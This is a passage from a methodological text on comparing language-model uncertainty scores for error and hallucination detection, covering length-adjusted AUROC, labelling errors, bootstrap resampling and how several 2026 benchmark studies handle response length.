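| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Information, before | Information, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

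Before the correction, the models' ranking by how informative their confidence was exactly reversed their ranking by accuracy. After the correction, Mistral dropped from first place to third, and the rank correlation weakened from −1.00 to −0.80. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six. On Natural Questions, the correlation disappeared.

Removing the labelling errors lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792. Errors that were independent of confidence would have pulled the AUROC towards 0.5, so removing them should have raised it. The program's mistakes were therefore related to the confidence score, and they had made Mistral's confidence look more informative than it was.

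Cacioli reports that Gemma had the least informative confidence on both datasets, but on Natural Questions Mistral had the lowest corrected figure, 0.085, compared with Gemma's 0.108. Before the correction, Mistral also had the highest figure on Natural Questions, 0.243.

The practical benefit of confidence is also hard to compare between models, because the least accurate model has the most room to improve. When each model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points for the Llama base model, 24 for the instruct version and 17 for Gemma. These gains were 55, 59 and 47 per cent of the largest possible when answering half the questions, which puts the instruct version first.

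The corrected labels still favour some models. In a further sample of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4 per cent of those that the corrected program still rejected were right. This share was 2.4 times as high for one model as for another, so small differences between the four models could change again with better marking.

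## Applying adjusted ROC analysis to a language-model benchmark

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared language-model uncertainty scores using an AROC adjusted for response length. The closest studies adjust for something else or use different labels. In effect, Movahhedrad and colleagues adjusted for the task, and Bulut adjusted for the problem.

In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjusted for length. They gave models questions about photographs and tested whether uncertainty scores separate questions with poor or ambiguous inputs from clean ones. One of their calculations fits the length trend to the clean questions alone, subtracts it from every score and computes the AUROC of the remainder. If the spread of scores is the same at every length, this gives the area under an AROC with clean questions as the controls. But a model can answer a question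 about a blurred photograph correctly, so the study doesn't measure how well the scores detect errors.

### Matching the estimate to the use

Pooled, adjusted and within-question AUROCs can rank the same scores differently, so an evaluator has to decide how people will use the scores before choosing an AUROC.

| How people will use the score | What to estimate |
|---|---|
| one threshold for all answers | pooled AUROC |
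| a separate threshold at each length, with equal false positive rates | AROC |
| choosing among several answers to one question | within-question AUROC |
| combining the score with the known length | gain in AUROC over length alone |

Equal false positive rates make sense when a right answer should have the same chance of passing regardless of its length. For example, a company may not want people who ask for detailed answers to see more false warnings than people who ask for brief ones. Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio point out that the share of wrong answers detected can still differ between covariate values.

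This policy catches fewer errors for the same amount of checking. In the example with 200 answers, suppose score A is normally distributed with equal spread among right and wrong answers. Thresholds that flag 20 per cent of right answers at each length would flag 74 answers, 54 of them wrong. Checking the 74 answers most likely to be wrong, given both A and length, would find 65 errors, and would flag nearly half of the right long answers and almost none of the right short ones.

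Users who want to find as many errors as possible therefore need the last row of the table, which compares a regression on length alone with one that also uses the score. Both regressions must allow for a curved relation between length and risk. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of chest-radiograph interpretation, 59 per cent of the shortest fifth of outputs contained hallucinations, compared with 35 per cent of the next fifth and 97 per cent of the longest. If a regression assumes that risk only rises with length, a score can seem to add information just because it reflects the effect of length that the regression missed.

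The gain from adding other predictors to length can be small. In *HalluCXR*, a logistic regression on length alone had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding confidence, question type and data stratum raised it to 0.858. *HalluCXR* also reports an AUROC of 0.782 for length alone across all models. A logistic regression whose only term is length ranks outputs exactly as length does, so the 0.843 must come from different outputs or a more flexible model. The gain of 0.015 is a fair measure of what the other predictors add only if both regressions treated length the same way.

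On benchmarks with one answer per question, which rule out within-question comparisons, Bulut recommends measuring the gain over a question-only baseline.

### A procedure for one fixed set of answers

The steps below compare scores by AROC and report the other estimates alongside it.

1. Choose the use. Write down the scores and their directions, the unit of length, the correctness function, the length groups or regression, and the weights.
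2. Have people mark a sample of answers of different lengths. Compare the correctness function's error rates across lengths, separately for right and wrong answers.
3. Plot the error rate against length. Then plot each score against length, showing right and wrong answers separately.
4. Estimate each score's distribution among right answers at each length, using length groups or a regression fitted to right answers only.
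5. Calculate the placement value of every wrong answer, then the adjusted AUROC and the detection rate at a 5 per cent false positive rate.
6. Check the adjustment. With length groups, token count should have an adjusted AUROC near 0.50. With a regression, the right answers' own placement values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every length.
7. Resample the questions with replacement, keeping all the answers to a question together, and repeat steps 4 and 5 for every score. Record the difference between each pair of scores. About 1,000 repetitions give an interval for each difference.
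8. For every score and for length alone, report the pooled and adjusted AUROCs, the AUROC in each length group, and the gain over length. Give the numbers of right and wrong answers in each group.

The human marking in step 2 takes the most work. An evaluator needs about 435 right answers in each of two length groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5 to 10 per cent. Santilli and colleagues recommend validating LM judges against people for each new task or dataset, so a judge that did well on another benchmark still needs this check.

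The plots in step 3 may show that adjustment won't change a score's curve. If response lengths barely vary, there is also little to adjust for. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* limits its length analysis to one dataset for this reason.

Step 7 refits the length model in every repetition. Janes and colleagues acknowledge that their software doesn't refit its regressions when it estimates incremental value, and say that repeating the whole process would be better. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) does this for probes. It resamples the questions 1,000 times, keeping each question's answers together, and each time refits the regressions that remove length from the probe scores.

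For a simple average, if each question has ten answers with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the standard error is 2.3 times the estimate from resampling single answers. Questions can also be related. Movahhedrad and colleagues kept all CoQA questions about the same story together when they split their data, and a bootstrap should also keep them together when resampling.

### A published comparison with most of these figures

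In *UMAS*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) report most of the figures in step 8, for systems in which several copies of a language model discuss a question. Their score, also called UMAS, adjusts the log-probability of each response according to how confident the other participants were, then averages the results over the whole discussion. They compared it with older scores in 20 settings (two models, two forms of discussion and five datasets). To control for length, they divided the answers in each setting into four equal groups by length and averaged the groups' AUROCs, weighted by group size.

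| Score | Pooled | Within length groups | Gain over length |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAS | 0.745 | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| UMAS without the confidence adjustment | 0.709 | 0.669 | 0.044 |
| CoCoA* (probability combined with agreement) | 0.625 | 0.587 | 0.020 |
| sequence probability | 0.621 | 0.584 | 0.018 |
| predictive entropy | 0.617 | 0.611 | 0.041 |
| perplexity | 0.560 | 0.579 | 0.019 |
| length alone | 0.663 | 0.560 | |

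Length alone beat all four older scores on the pooled AUROC but came last within the length groups. Controlling for length moved predictive entropy from fifth of the six methods to third, although the paper states that the ranking did not change. UMAS stayed first, although its lead over the best older score shrank from 0.12 to 0.08.

Length still had an AUROC of 0.56 within the groups, so four groups were too few to remove its effect. UMAS is built from total log-probabilities, which depend on length, so part of its 0.693 may come from the remaining differences in length. The last column is a better check because the regression uses each answer's exact length. UMAS had the largest gain, which was statistically significant in 14 of the 20 settings.

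Li and colleagues also marked responses to the short-answer datasets under seven definitions of correctness, which differ mainly in how a program or model finds the final answer in a response. UMAS beat the best older score by at least 0.08 under all seven. But none relies on human marking, so they could share an error.

This study also weights length groups differently from an AROC, using each group's total number of answers instead of its number of wrong answers. *LPDS* (2026), which tests how well measures of difficulty predict errors on variations of a problem, weights each group by its number of wrong-right pairs. Papers need to state their weights because "AUROC within groups" can refer to any of these three methods.

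### Whether to adjust for length

Length can be worth leaving in a score because it can contain real information about errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), response length alone had an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, so anyone who checked those solutions without considering length would miss a strong sign of error.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) gives a different defense of a score that varies with length. The score is a log-likelihood ratio summed over an answer's tokens, and some of the text generators in the study write longer answers than others. The paper argues that the score is legitimate because the method isn't told which generators write longer answers, whereas a baseline that counts tokens needs someone to decide whether long answers are the suspicious ones.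 With length regressed out, the AUROC for single answers changed by at most 0.01 in every comparison but one, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

Length may also be a consequence of uncertainty. An uncertain model may try several approaches, add qualifications or explain why it can't answer. Length and the uncertainty score then reflect the same uncertainty, and adjusting for length removes the information they share even though length hasn't distorted the score.

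Suppose that length and an uncertainty score each average one standard deviation higher among wrong answers than among right ones. Suppose also that their correlation is 0.5 within each group because both reflect the model's doubt. If both are normally distributed, each has an AUROC of 0.76, but the score's AUROC falls to 0.66 after adjusting for length. Combining the two gives 0.79. The same drop could also occur if length had inflated the score.

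*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that in one model, longer reasoning went with lower stated confidence, with a rank correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after controlling for question difficulty. It is hard to tell why. Writing more might lower the model's confidence, but the paper also offers a simpler explanation, that difficult questions require more tokens and receive lower confidence.

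Refusals can produce a similar pattern. The three models that Wang and colleagues had chosen in advance for their length analysis refused 46 to 71 per cent of questions about poor photographs and 1 to 3 per cent of clean questions. For two of these models, adding an uncertainty score to length changed the AUROC by only 0.01 in either direction. But length largely reflected refusals, which Wang and colleagues note can be read as expressions of uncertainty.

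However, an evaluator deciding whether a complicated method is worth using shouldn't credit it with information that a token count already provides. Length can also be unreliable in new settings. When *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared several signals on a new subject area, length lost the most accuracy in six of eight models and nearly tied for the largest loss in the other two.

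Adding a single instruction to the prompt can change whether response length or an uncertainty score better separates poor photographs from clean ones. With Google's Gemma 4 12B, length did better than the best uncertainty score, 0.87 to 0.77. After Wang and colleagues added "Answer with a short phrase" to the prompt, the uncertainty score did better, 0.88 to 0.82.

Adjustment can also show that a score that plausibly measures uncertainty mostly tracks length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 0.807 for one model on school mathematics problems, and removing the length trend lowered it to 0.474. If the trend was estimated from right and wrong answers together, as in the unlabelled version of Vashurin and colleagues' correction, removing it would also have removed some real information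 about errors. The count might then do better than 0.474 in an AROC analysis, though such a large drop suggests that length accounts for most of its accuracy.

The appropriate response depends on how length is related to error.

| Role of length | Effect of adjusting | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| longer answers contain more opportunities for error | removes real information | report the gain over length |
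| uncertainty makes the model write more | removes information that length and the score share | report the gain over length |
| length affects only the labels | reduces the distortion but may leave some | correct the labels first |

The gain over length is usually a fairer way to compare methods than the pooled or adjusted AUROC, because every method can use length and is credited only for what it adds. The AROC is still useful for checking whether a score works among answers of similar length. Neither measure gives a valid comparison if the labels are badly biased.

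### Labelling errors within length groups

Suppose the chance of a labelling error depends on an answer's length and on whether the answer is truly right, but is otherwise unrelated to the uncertainty score. The earlier formula for errors that are independent of the score then holds within each length group x:

measured AUROCₓ = ½ + kₓ(Aₓ − ½).

Here Aₓ is the score's true AUROC in the group, and kₓ is the share of "right" labels that are correct plus the share of "wrong" labels that are correct, minus one. As before, kₓ is the same for every score, so if it is positive, the expected order within the group doesn't change. A score that is truly best at every length will therefore have the best average, whatever weights the evaluator applies to the groups.

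The average may rank the scores incorrectly if each is better at some lengths, because groups with poor labels have less influence. In the 200-answer example, score B has an AUROC of 0.55 among short answers and 0.65 among long ones, while score C has 0.70 and 0.60. The table shows how two kinds of labelling error affect their adjusted AUROCs.

| Labels | B, long answers | C, long answers | B, adjusted | C, adjusted |
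|---|---|---|---|---|
| all correct | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.620 |
| half of the right long answers marked wrong | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.618 | 0.609 |
| a quarter of the wrong long answers marked right | 0.575 | 0.550 | 0.569 | 0.588 |

In every row, B is still better among long answers and C among short ones. But in the last row, B's advantage among long answers shrinks from 0.050 to 0.025 while C's advantage among short answers stays at 0.15, so C has the higher adjusted AUROC.

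The order in the middle row isn't a coincidence. If right answers marked wrong are the only mistakes, the area under the AROC always keeps the true order of the scores. Every "right" label is then correct, so kₓ is the share of the group's "wrong" labels that are correct. The AROC weights each group by its number of "wrong" labels, and multiplying that number by kₓ gives the number of answers that are truly wrong. As a result,

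measured area = ½ + (W/W*)(true area − ½),

where W is the number of truly wrong answers and W* the number labelled wrong. The ratio W/W* is the same for every score. A plain average over the groups doesn't have this property, and neither does the pooled AUROC. This is a practical advantage of the AROC, because the most frequent error of word-overlap marking is to reject right answers for their extra words.

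Adjusting for length can't correct labelling errors that are related to the score through something other than length. Suppose 50 right and 50 wrong answers all have ten tokens, and a word-overlap rule rejects ten of the right answers because they use different words from the reference. Score X is unrelated to these errors and has a true AUROC of 0.80. Score Y is higher for unusual wording, so it ranks the ten rejected answers above every accepted one. If Y ranks a wrong answer above an accepted answer 80 per cent of the time and above a rejected one 40 per cent of the time, its true AUROC is 0.72. With the faulty labels, the AUROC of X falls to 0.75 and that of Y rises to 0.83. Adjusting for length changes neither figure, because all the answers have the same length.

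Wide length groups can cause a milder version of this problem. If a rule rejects the longest correct answers in a group, its mistakes still correlate with any score that rises with length within that group.

### Small groups and missing overlap

Dividing the answers into more length groups makes the result for each group less precise, but may barely affect the precision of the average across groups. Suppose a benchmark has 200 wrong and 800 right answers, both spread evenly over the range of lengths. For an uninformative score, the approximate standard errors are as follows.

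| Length groups | Wrong, right answers per group | One group's AUROC | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, 800 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 40, 160 | 0.051 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 20, 80 | 0.073 | 0.023 |

With ten groups, the 95 per cent interval for a single group is about ±0.14, too wide to separate most pairs of scores. Fanjul-Hevia and colleagues suggest the AROC as a summary when the sample is too small to estimate the covariate-specific curves accurately. The AROC, an average of those curves, still loses precision if correct answers are scarce at the lengths where most errors occur.

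*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports results by length for two detectors of hallucinated text. Its Latent Critic had a higher AUROC than an external judge in all four length quartiles. Among the longest tenth of outputs, the AUROC was 0.865 ± 0.080 for the Critic and 0.803 ± 0.106 for the judge, though the paper acknowledges that 31 examples are too few to settle the comparison. The paper also describes the results as proof that length doesn't confound the Critic's advantage. That claim is too strong, because outputs in the longest quartile range from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still affect the comparison within it.

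An evaluator who excludes wrong answers because no right answers have similar lengths should report how many were excluded, since they may be the errors that users most need to catch. If refusals cause the mismatch in length, the evaluator can treat them as a separate group and report results with and without them.

Matching on length also restricts the data to lengths found in both kinds of answer. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), which studies answers based on retrieved documents, matched hallucinated and other answers within length bins. Length alone then had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530 for all eight combinations of model and dataset, so the bins were narrow enough. The matched samples contained 746 to 2,208 answers. As with the matched PSA data, the evaluator should still compare answers within the bins instead of pooling them.

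A limit on output length can hide how much lengths differ. Wang and colleagues scored only the first 20 tokens of each answer, and for most of their models more than 90 per cent of the answers about poor photographs reached that limit. Answers that would have run to 21 and 200 tokens then appear to have nearly the same length. The evaluator should record the full length, or at least mark the answers that the limit cut off.

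### Several confounders

The relation between length and error may depend on another covariate, such as the model. In *HalluCXR*, length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782 across all models, but between 0.88 and 0.91 within each of three models. An output that is long for one model may be of ordinary length for another, so the evaluator has to adjust for length separately for each model.

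Adding covariates can also change what the adjusted AUROC measures. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* removes the effects of both response length and average log-probability from its probe scores. This suits a test of what a probe adds to the model's own token probabilities. The same adjustment would make no sense in a ranking that included perplexity, which is calculated from the average log-probability alone and would therefore get an adjusted AUROC of exactly 0.5.

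When there are too many covariates to stratify by all of them, the evaluator can predict each answer's chance of being wrong from the covariates alone and group answers with similar predictions. If the prediction model is accurate, right and wrong answers in a narrow group will have a similar mix of lengths, tasks and difficulty levels. Tracking these covariates then does little to raise a score's AUROC within the group, although the covariates can still add variation that lowers it. The method doesn't help with unmeasured covariates.

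### Choosing the adjustment before seeing the results

An evaluator can measure response length in words or tokens, divide the responses into four or ten groups by length, and weight the groups in several ways. Each choice may be reasonable, but trying them all and reporting only the most favourable result would bias the comparison.

Wang and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show how much the choice can matter. The three figures below all describe how well the model's uncertainty scores separate poor photographs from clean ones after controlling for length.

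| Form of length control | AUROC |
|---|---|
| length of the answer up to the 20-token limit | 0.51 |
| full length of the answer | 0.66 |
| only lengths shared by at least five answers of each kind | 0.73 |

The scores look useless in the first row and fairly good in the last. Wang and colleagues used the first row as their main result. Before seeing any results, they had decided to calculate two length-controlled AUROCs for each score and keep the lower one. They had also registered in advance that a score needed to exceed 0.60. They picked the best score on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, which lowered its AUROC by at most 0.03. Keeping the lower figure protects against overstating a score's accuracy, but it can hide a score that works, so the other figures belong in the paper too.

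The same applies to the mix of tasks and lengths. Movahhedrad and colleagues warn that choosing a convenient range of mixes after seeing the results changes the claim. They also say that they added their rank adjustment after the main analysis.

Evaluators who didn't register their choices in advance can still report the results under all the reasonable alternatives and whether the methods' ranking changes. They can also publish a table with one row per answer, giving the question, length, label and every score. Other researchers could then repeat the comparison with different length groups, weights or labels without running the models again.
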